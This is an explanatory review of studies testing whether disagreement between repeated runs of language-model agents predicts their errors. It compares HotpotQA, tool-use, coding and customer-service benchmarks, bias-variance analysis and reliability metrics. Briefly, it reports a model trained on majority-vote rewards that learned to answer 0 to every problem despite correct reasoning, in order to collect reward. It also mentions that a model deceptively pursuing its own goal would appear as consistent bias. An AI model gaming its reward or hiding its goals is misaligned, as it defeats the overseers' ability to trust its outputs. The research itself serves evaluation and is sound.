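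The AUROC column shows how well disagreement predicted that a model's most common answer was wrong. It uses the measure that worked best for each model, which was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the others. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the measure was chosen on the same questions. They also don't show how many false alarms the warning produces. At the threshold Mehta chose for Claude, the warning caught 64% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the questions it flagged had a wrong answer, so a reviewer would check about three correct answers for every error.

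The warning also depends on random sampling. In a smaller test with 20 questions, Claude and Gemini took the same route every time they ran a question at temperature zero. Their accuracy was 85% and 75% respectively, the same as at temperature 0.7. A company running these agents at temperature zero would therefore see just as many errors but no disagreement between runs. To get a warning, it would need extra runs at a higher temperature.

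### Voting and filtering

A company can take a majority vote across repeated runs, or it can accept an answer only when every run agrees and otherwise abstain, which is a form of selective prediction. Mehta simulated both approaches with samples of three runs.

| Model | Single run | Majority vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
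| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points, compared with 5 to 17 in earlier work on questions that a model answers in one response. Mehta's explanation is that an agent's errors tend to be systematic, because a wrong search early on commits the agent to the wrong documents. If most runs make the same mistake, voting selects the wrong answer.

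Filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but a single run would have correctly answered most of the questions that the filter rejected and passed to a person. We can work out a single run's accuracy on those questions by subtraction, because when three runs agree, each gives the same answer. For Claude, the accepted questions contribute 0.618 × 87.8, or 54.3 points, of its overall 81.5%. The other 27.2 points come from the 38.2% of questions that the filter rejected, so a single run was right on about 71% of those. The equivalent figures are 69% for GPT-5 and 58% for Llama.

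About one in eight answers that these three models agreed on was still wrong. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy only to 90.2% and cut the share of questions it answered to 48%. That might be good enough for drafting research notes, but an agent that sends money would need further checks.

Gemini gained almost nothing from the filter, even though disagreement predicted its errors best. The filter compared only final answers, but the disagreement that predicted Gemini's errors was in its actions. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on the 122 questions where its ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions. Those questions are 61% of the total, close to the share that the answer filter accepted, so comparing actions would have worked far better for this model, but it would have required ten runs per question instead of three.

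### Whether disagreement only reflects difficulty

Hard questions tend to cause both variation and failure, so Mehta scored each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models on it and compared questions of similar difficulty. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on questions with two or fewer action sequences than on those with four or more. A negative number means the model was less accurate on the more consistent questions.

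| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 45.3 |
| Easy (132) | −0.5 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| Medium (32) | 6.4 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.8 | 8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |

Most of the gaps are much smaller within each group. The negative gaps on hard questions are partly due to the grading, which rejected some correct answers, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". When Mehta graded by word overlap, all four gaps on hard questions were positive, at 9 to 16 points. Some of the comparisons involve fewer than ten consistent questions, so the individual figures are imprecise.

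Mehta also calculated the partial correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy, adjusting for difficulty. It was −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama. All three were statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation in accuracy. For Claude, the partial correlation was 0.01, so no association remained after the adjustment.

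Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to explain. That explanation is incomplete, because Claude's results still varied enough to produce a raw gap of 26 points, larger than Llama's. Difficulty probably accounts for most of that gap. But the adjustment for difficulty may be too strict for every model. The tested model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of each difficulty score, so the adjustment removes some of the failures that disagreement is supposed to predict.

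Longer runs have more points at which they can differ, and the number of distinct sequences rose with the average number of steps in all four models (correlations of 0.50 to 0.74). *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* cites work on coding agents by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that the link between longer runs and failure largely reversed once they controlled for difficulty. A consistency measure that rises with length could also mislead unless the analysis controls for difficulty.

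How much this matters depends on what the warning is for. A company that wants to know which tasks its agent will fail benefits from having the hard ones flagged, whatever the reason, but it may not need repeated runs to find them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only properties of a coding task that are fixed before any run starts, and that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. Mehta's figures come from HotpotQA, which is too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that repeated runs should be compared with an estimate of difficulty as well as with random guessing.

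### Tool choices and arguments

Unlike HotpotQA agents, which only look things up, the agents in Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also send emails and create calendar events. They use ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

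The study measures consistency in two ways. *Tool-sequence similarity* compares the names of the tools in the order the agent called them, using the same edit-distance formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for the order of actions. *Argument consistency* compares the values the agent passed to the tools. At each step, it is the number of values two runs share divided by the number of distinct values across both. For example, two runs might schedule a meeting with the same date, time and duration, but one calls it "Design Review" and the other "Review with Bob". They share three of five distinct values, so their argument consistency at that step is 0.6.

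Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, so the agents usually chose the same tools but gave them somewhat different arguments. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered both scores, to 0.79 and 0.52.

Yagubyan then found that model-task combinations with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. One chart in the study gives almost the same two percentages for the top and bottom thirds, so the gap between halves may be smaller than reported. Argument consistency had no statistically significant relationship with correctness (r = 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that varying the arguments is harmless and that tool-sequence similarity can stand in for reliability when nobody knows the right answer.

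The grading makes the first conclusion hard to interpret. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, passed suitable values for certain key arguments and gave a final response of the expected kind. If a task requires the agent to look up Alice's address and then email her, and three of ten runs skip the lookup, those three runs fail the rubric. They also differ from the other seven, which lowers tool-sequence similarity to 0.77. The same omission therefore counts as both disagreement and failure. It may well be a real failure, but a fairer test would grade the outcome separately, as τ-bench does by inspecting the shop's database at the end.

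Yagubyan also didn't control for difficulty. Tasks that need more tool calls give agents more chances both to vary and to leave something out. Llama 3.3 70B had a similarity of 0.71, while the other models ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. If Llama was also less accurate, some of the association comes from comparing a weaker model with stronger ones. Even ignoring these problems, tool-sequence similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness (a correlation of 0.32).

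The claim that tool arguments don't matter has even less support. The rubric checked only key arguments, so changes to the others could not count as errors. The sample is also small, at most 114 combinations of model and task. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.12 therefore runs from about −0.07 to 0.30, and its upper end is nearly as high as the correlation for tool sequences. Arguments such as the amount of a refund often determine whether an action does harm.

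### The same measures on other tasks

*GraphACM* tested both studies' measures on three newer models: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), AppWorld (where agents write code to operate apps) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Each model attempted each task ten times, and a task counted as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded.

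Mehta's count of distinct sequences predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.63. It did well on ALFWorld (0.66 to 0.87) but was close to chance on AppWorld (0.48 to 0.53). AppWorld runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, and a single extra step makes two sequences count as different. Most tasks there probably had nearly as many distinct sequences as runs, so the count would have varied little between tasks.

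Argument consistency averaged higher than tool-sequence similarity in Yagubyan's study (0.73 versus 0.67), the reverse of the order in the original study. Arguments can matter, as in the household tasks, where the command "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps and only its argument showed where the agent went.

*GraphACM* also proposes its own measure, which averaged 0.81. The method finds points at which several runs reached the same situation and compares what each did next, because runs that have diverged may face quite different situations by, say, their fifth steps. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 made the same choice, so that point scores 0.44. The score for the task combines all such points, giving more weight to those that more runs reached and none to those that only one run reached. Some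 of the measure's success may come from length, because failed ALFWorld runs lasted two to three times as long as successful ones and so had more time to reach situations that other runs did not. None of the seven rival methods in the comparison used length alone.

The new measure did worse on WebShop (0.64 to 0.72) than on the other two benchmarks (0.75 to 0.96). When shopping, agents nearly always search, open a product, choose options and buy, so they follow much the same path whether they buy the right item or the wrong one.

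*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared one main run with three further runs, using five models and 478 tasks. The tasks came from a function-calling benchmark and from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Bouchard and Chauhan tried several ways of comparing actions and took the best for each pairing of model and benchmark, which gave an average AUROC of 0.71. Taking the best each time inflates the average, but the result is in line with Mehta's.

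In some of their tests, higher agreement between runs was associated with failure. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and when a separate model judged whether its runs had reached the same outcome, agreement predicted success with an AUROC of 0.34, well below chance. Across τ²-bench, that judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs and 40% of pairs of failed runs. Agreement usually predicts success because successful runs are more alike than failed ones. But if an agent nearly always fails, its rare successes differ from its failures, while the failures still agree with each other fairly often. The telecom figure is imprecise because only 12 runs succeeded. Still, a company should know roughly how often its agent succeeds before it treats agreement as reassuring.

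Different measures of consistency can also give conflicting results for the same agent, so a finding based on one measure may not hold for another. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 coding tasks and compared the number of steps, the commands and the final code changes. Variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the commands (a correlation of 0.14) and no more closely related to variation in the code changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least in its number of steps and most in its code changes, and it fixed the most bugs.

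### Asking the agent how confident it is

In Mehta's HotpotQA study, disagreement between runs predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings did, although asking for a rating takes less compute than running an agent several more times. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. The confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48, which are close to chance, and combining them with disagreement did not improve the predictions.

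Later results are more favorable to asking the agent how confident it is. In the *GraphACM* comparison, stated confidence averaged 0.77, ahead of every consistency measure except the new one. Bouchard and Chauhan found the two approaches about equal, with self-assessment averaging 0.69. Part of the difference may be that an agent in the household simulation can often see whether the saltshaker reached the cabinet, whereas a HotpotQA agent gets no sign that its answer is right. The newer models may also judge themselves better. However, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

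Repeated sampling also helps little in checking a single action before an agent takes it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models, sampling ten versions of each function call. The entropy of the ten versions predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.72. The probability that the model assigned to one version scored 0.76 and took far less computation, but only companies with access to the model's token probabilities can use this method.

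### Whether the first steps give a warning

A warning is most useful before the agent has done anything irreversible. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. He recommends that companies record an agent's usual tool sequence, compare the first two calls of each new run with it, and send any deviation to a person or restart the run. Mehta also found early differences, at least for Llama, whose runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions. But agreement at that step barely predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama.

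The two findings are compatible because Yagubyan measured when runs diverge, not whether early divergence leads to failure. Yagubyan's tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for easy ones and 3.0 for hard ones, so the first two calls were often most of the run. Mehta's runs averaged four to five steps, which makes their second step a better test of whether early divergence predicts failure.

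Mehta's figures for Llama are not entirely consistent with each other. Llama answered 71.7% of questions correctly when its runs diverged by the second step and 85.8% when they diverged later, which suggests that early divergence helps somewhat to predict errors. The AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than random guessing, comes from a subset of 100 questions, so chance could explain part of the discrepancy.

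Other studies' results mostly agree with Mehta's. In τ²-bench, Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement on the first action had an average AUROC of only 0.54, because the agent nearly always begins by writing to the customer. They also replayed GPT-4o-mini's airline runs and resampled only its next action at each point, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.59. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked five measures of uncertainty across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. None had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the runs, and none had reached 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete. The AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85 once the run was complete, but by then a customer-service agent may already have paid the refund.

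Early steps can still contain useful information that agreement between runs doesn't capture. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of small models. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the classifiers predicted failure after the first round with an AUROC of 0.86 for one Qwen model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, while the first round was uninformative for Llama-3.2-3B. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents corrupted tool results and found that simple features of the first tool interaction, such as how many words the question shared with the returned text, helped predict later failure.

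Task difficulty could also explain some of these early successes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* points out that a classifier that recognizes hard tasks will score well on a test that combines runs from many tasks, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company could still use such a classifier to choose which tasks to delegate. But to decide whether to stop a particular refund after two steps, the company would need evidence from repeated attempts at the same request, including both successes and failures.

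## The view that consistency misses the errors that matter

An agent that makes the same wrong decision on every run will pass any test that checks only for disagreement. Critics of consistency testing argue that agreement shows only that a model repeats its answer, which may be because it learned a misconception or misreads an instruction the same way each time. For three of the four models in Mehta's HotpotQA study, when all three runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about one time in eight.

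The critics also consider repeated mistakes more dangerous than random ones. Suppose an agent always refunds the full price of an order, even when the customer paid part of it with a voucher. Every shop that uses the agent will overpay on every such refund. A repeated mistake is easier to fix than a random one once somebody notices it, but a consistency test won't reveal it.

### Two agents that each fail a fifth of the time

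Two hypothetical agents approve or reject refund requests, and each is right 80% of the time. The erratic agent has a 20% chance of error on every request. The systematic agent always gets the same fifth of requests wrong, perhaps the ones involving vouchers, and the rest right. A shop runs its agent several times on each request before paying any refund. If every run gives the same decision, the shop acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the request to a person.

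The erratic agent is right in all three runs on 51.2% of requests (0.8³) and wrong in all three on 0.8% (0.2³). The shop therefore acts on 52% of requests, and only 1.5% of those decisions are wrong.

| Runs that must agree | Erratic agent: requests acted on | Erratic agent: wrong decisions among those | Systematic agent: requests acted on | Systematic agent: wrong decisions among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
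| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 5.9% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 1.5% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 100% | 20% |

The two agents also differ under majority voting. Taking the majority answer from five runs raises the erratic agent's accuracy from 80% to 94% but leaves the systematic agent's at 80%. A company that chose between them on consistency alone would pick the systematic agent, because its answers don't vary between runs.

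Even for the erratic agent, disagreement doesn't identify risky requests, because every request has the same 20% risk of error. If three trial runs split, a fourth is still 80% likely to be right. The filter works because several runs rarely make the same mistake, so the shop has to run the agent several times on every live request to benefit from it.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians call these two kinds of error bias and variance. Bias is the gap between a system's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual results scatter around their average. If the reference answers contain no mistakes, the average squared error equals bias² + variance.

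Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, calculated by summing the variance over all questions and dividing by the summed error. A value of 0 means the model's errors all repeat, and a value of 1 means they are all inconsistent. In classical statistics, the variation comes from retraining a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary the random sampling and, in some prompts, the worked examples.

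The arithmetic is simple when a run can only pass or fail. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a share p of runs pass, then:

- the error is 1 − p
- bias² is (1 − p)², which is also the chance that two independent runs both fail
- the variance is p(1 − p).

For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every request, so bias² is 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. For the systematic agent, the variance is zero on every request, so its error-incoherence is 0. With pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would succeed if rerun.

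### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model regards being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question, which for the multiple-choice benchmarks meant three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples. They found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question. A company that has run one task three times therefore can't tell how much of its agent's error on that task is bias.

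In the coding tasks, the agent worked in a command-line environment for up to 250 messages or one hour, and unit tests then checked its code. Each test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the error was the average squared distance from a perfect score. If two runs each pass three of four tests, the error is all bias when they fail the same test, but half bias and half variance when they fail different ones. This scoring gives partial credit, including for tests that the original code already passed, so a low error doesn't mean that the agent fixed the bug.

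Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In coding, it started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, while for o4-mini it started higher and rose less. Longer tasks tended to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question or bug. Runs with more reasoning or more actions than the median were about as successful as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

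The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether this comparison shows anything about the models. On many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answer choices, while a long one could support several. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers from any model. This is a good objection to general conclusions about how AI systems behave, but it matters less to a company deciding whether to compare runs, because the errors in longer runs are more varied under either explanation.

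The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions at every level of difficulty, which the researchers judged by how long the largest model reasoned. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but held steady or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias at every difficulty, but their variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The pattern was similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

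If failures on longer tasks vary more, comparing several runs of a long task should expose a larger share of them, which favors the task claim. The transfer claim looks weaker, because a large model's few remaining errors on easy questions mostly repeat, while its errors on hard questions still vary. Such a model could look very consistent on trivia and still behave erratically in a long refund dispute. Both points are inferences from the study, which did not test whether inconsistency predicts failure. High error-incoherence also doesn't guarantee a useful warning, since the erratic agent has a value of 0.8 but disagreement can't be used to rank its requests by risk.

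*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds the objection that error-incoherence is only a share of the total error. Suppose an agent fails 5% of short tasks with an error-incoherence of 0.4, and 50% of long tasks with an error-incoherence of 0.8. Bias makes up 60% of the error on short tasks and only 20% on long ones, but the chance that two runs of the same task both fail rises from 3% to 10%. Repeated failures can therefore become more common even as they make up a smaller share of the error. They may also include the most serious failures, since Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, agrees that a model deceptively pursuing its own goal would show up as bias.

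Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of combining answers. They took 320 samples from o4-mini on each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change, just as voting helps the erratic agent but not the systematic one. They note that combining answers is often impractical for agents, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. A shop, for example, would have to compare an agent's proposed refunds before paying any of them.

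### Repeated mistakes on facts and in code

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors were when nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered trivia and science questions. They counted an error as repeated if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples, taken at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same thing. Varied errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors held steady or became slightly more common. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions, and it means that comparing samples catches a smaller share of the factual errors in larger models.

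In this experiment, which Althoubi cites, semantic entropy detected varied errors well but did slightly worse than chance on repeated ones. It fell below chance because samples of a repeated error never disagree, whereas samples of a correct answer sometimes do. Other methods also did worse on repeated errors but still beat chance. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75. Classifiers that used the model's internal state averaged 0.75 when Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

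Adding the internal state of a second model, which had read the first model's answer, raised that average to 0.83. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A company worried about repeated mistakes may therefore learn more from one run of a different model than from ten more runs of its own. That advantage may shrink as models grow, though. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

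A coding agent can misread a task the same way on every run. For example, it might make a program ignore empty file names when the task is to reject them. Five runs could then produce five similar patches, none of which passes the tests. *Consistency Amplifies* (2026), a study of agents on SWE-bench, attributes 71% of Claude's failures to the same wrong interpretation recurring across runs.

That figure rests on very little data. Mehta reports that Claude resolved 58% of attempts on the original set of ten tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama. All ten tasks came from the astronomy library astropy. With five runs per task, Claude failed 21 times out of 50, so the 71% figure represents 15 failures. Three tasks that Claude failed on every run would account for those 15. The result shows that a fairly successful agent can fail consistently, but three tasks are too few to show how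 often this happens elsewhere.

### Training that makes models more uniform

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When only correct answers are rewarded, the model becomes more consistent and more accurate on average, but the hardest problems can be an exception.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems and sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, mostly because it improved on problems it had already solved fairly often. After training, it never solved 17% of the test problems that it had previously solved in only one to four of 256 attempts.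 Its answers became less varied, as measured by entropy, at every level of difficulty, including on the hardest problems, where it made almost no gain in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues blame how this kind of training handles failure. The model might attempt each problem eight times per round. If all eight attempts are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce, so the problem doesn't affect the update. Easier problems still change the model, and those changes can make correct answers to the hard problem even rarer.

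Training can also reduce the variety of answers while making the text more varied. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using 32 answers per question. According to Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), that comparison found more uncertainty about individual tokens after training but less variety in the final answers. An evaluator who compared the wording of the reasoning might therefore miss that the model was reaching fewer different conclusions.

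Liu's own experiments mainly concern preference tuning, which trains a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. Before this and other post-training, Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0% of the TruthfulQA questions tested, compared with 28.5% afterward. Disagreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on such questions, because all ten answers agree. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens still helped a little, with an AUROC of 0.60 in Liu's main experiment.

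The size of this effect depends on the training recipe. Liu followed a separate model through its training stages. The share of questions on which all the model's answers had the same meaning rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, then to 4.0% after preference tuning. In a model trained with another recipe, the share reached only 0.5%. The estimates also depend on the software method used to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. In the main experiment, the share was 40% with one method and 79% with another.

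Some developers go further and reward agreement, so they can train on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem many times and is rewarded for every answer that matches the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that this method and others that reward confidence make a model's already likely answers even more likely. Performance improves at first if those answers tend to be right, but it eventually collapses as training continues. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

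*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on science problems with majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem. In one example, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave 0 as its final answer. Because every attempt agreed, the model earned the full reward, and it would also have earned a perfect agreement score.

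This kind of training can also entrench less extreme errors. *SIMIT* (2026) analyzes it mathematically, and the results apply to wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model initially gives an answer at least 75% of the time and each round of training uses 32 attempts, that answer has at least a 98% chance of still being the most common after ten rounds. This result treats each problem in isolation, and *SIMIT* acknowledges that learning from other problems can overturn a wrong majority.

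An experiment in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that such learning can be substantial. Training Qwen3-4B on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers and four-answer votes by 17 to 19 percentage points, and of 64-answer votes by about 8 points. Many of the rewards were wrong, but the errors differed enough between problems that the model improved in much the same way as one trained on correct answers. For part of the training, however, the votes became steadily more concentrated while the majority answer's accuracy stayed flat.

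Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more accurate, but we can't infer how much more accurate from an increase in agreement. A company that sets an agreement threshold for one version of a model should recheck the threshold after further training, because the new version may pass more often without being right more often. These experiments used questions with definite answers, so they don't show how large the effect is for agents that issue refunds or edit files.

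### What a partial warning is worth

Defenders of consistency testing reply that a test can miss many errors and still be useful if it catches others with little effort. Mehta emphasizes that measuring disagreement between runs requires no extra training and no access to the model's internals. An agent that only repeats the same errors is also an extreme case, since real agents make both varied and repeated errors.

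Suppose a shop's agent always gets 10% of refund requests wrong and has a one-in-nine chance of error on each of the others. It fails 20% of the time overall, and half of its failures are repeated mistakes. If the shop requires three runs to agree, the agent acts on 73 of every 100 requests and makes about 10 wrong decisions, instead of the 20 a single run would make. The shop must pay for three runs and have a person review the other 27 requests. This is worthwhile if wrong refunds are expensive enough.

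Consistency can also be valuable for its own sake. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* treats repeatable behavior as part of working correctly, because companies often retry tasks. Two customers with identical claims should also get the same decision. But a shop's agent can meet that standard by wrongly rejecting both claims.

The reply justifies acting on disagreement, but it doesn't justify trusting agreement. In the example with both kinds of error, about 14% of the unanimous decisions are wrong, and nearly all of those are repeated mistakes that more runs would not remove. The shop can find them by having a person check a random sample of unanimous decisions against the refund policy. Even for the systematic agent, which makes the same decision on every run, the chance that the person would find no mistake in 30 such checks is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%.

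## The view that reliability has several parts to be measured directly

Checking decisions against the refund policy tests correctness directly, and Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to measure every part of reliability directly too. They divide it into consistency, robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (knowing when a failure is likely) and safety (limiting the harm from failures). An agent can do well on one and badly on another, so in their view measuring one part can't replace measuring the others.

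The four parts come from safety engineering, which addresses properties that an average success rate doesn't measure. US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and sensors to be tested at extreme temperatures. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and aviation's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Twelve metrics

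Four of the twelve metrics measure consistency: the outcome score (2p − 1)², the two trajectory scores, and a score for resources such as cost and time. To calculate the resource score, Rabanser and colleagues divide each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, average these ratios to get r, and take e^(−r). The score is 1 if resource use never varies, and 0.61 if the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource.

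Each of the three robustness metrics is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes are tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions.

Three metrics measure predictability using the agent's own confidence ratings. *Calibration* is high when the ratings match the agent's success rates, for example when it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. *Discrimination* is the AUROC of the ratings, which is high when successes tend to get higher ratings than failures. An agent that rates every task at 70% and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which tasks to check. The third metric, 1 minus the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

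For safety, *compliance* is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. *Harm severity* covers only the runs with violations. Each of these runs gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 based on its worst violation, and the harm severity score is 1 minus the average weight. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. Comparing outcomes would not reveal the problem because the run counts as a success.

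### How the tests worked

The June 2026 version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, code and files.

The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Removing those tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Predictability rose because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

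The protocol had six parts:

- *Repeats.* Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
- *Rewording.* GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- *Faults.* Software made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and incomplete data.
- *Formats.* Fields got new names and values got new formats, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
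- *Confidence.* After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- *Violations.* GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken rules on matters such as refund amounts and identity checks.

The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries each call selected for a fault up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls.

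The rewordings did not always mean the same thing as the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Rabanser and colleagues removed formatting debris and very short outputs, but they describe no check of meaning like the one Faghih and colleagues used.

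### Two years of progress

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen steeply. The table shows seven of the 15 models, with scores from Princeton's tracker averaged over the two benchmarks. Overall reliability is the mean of the three columns to its right.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
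|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
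| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

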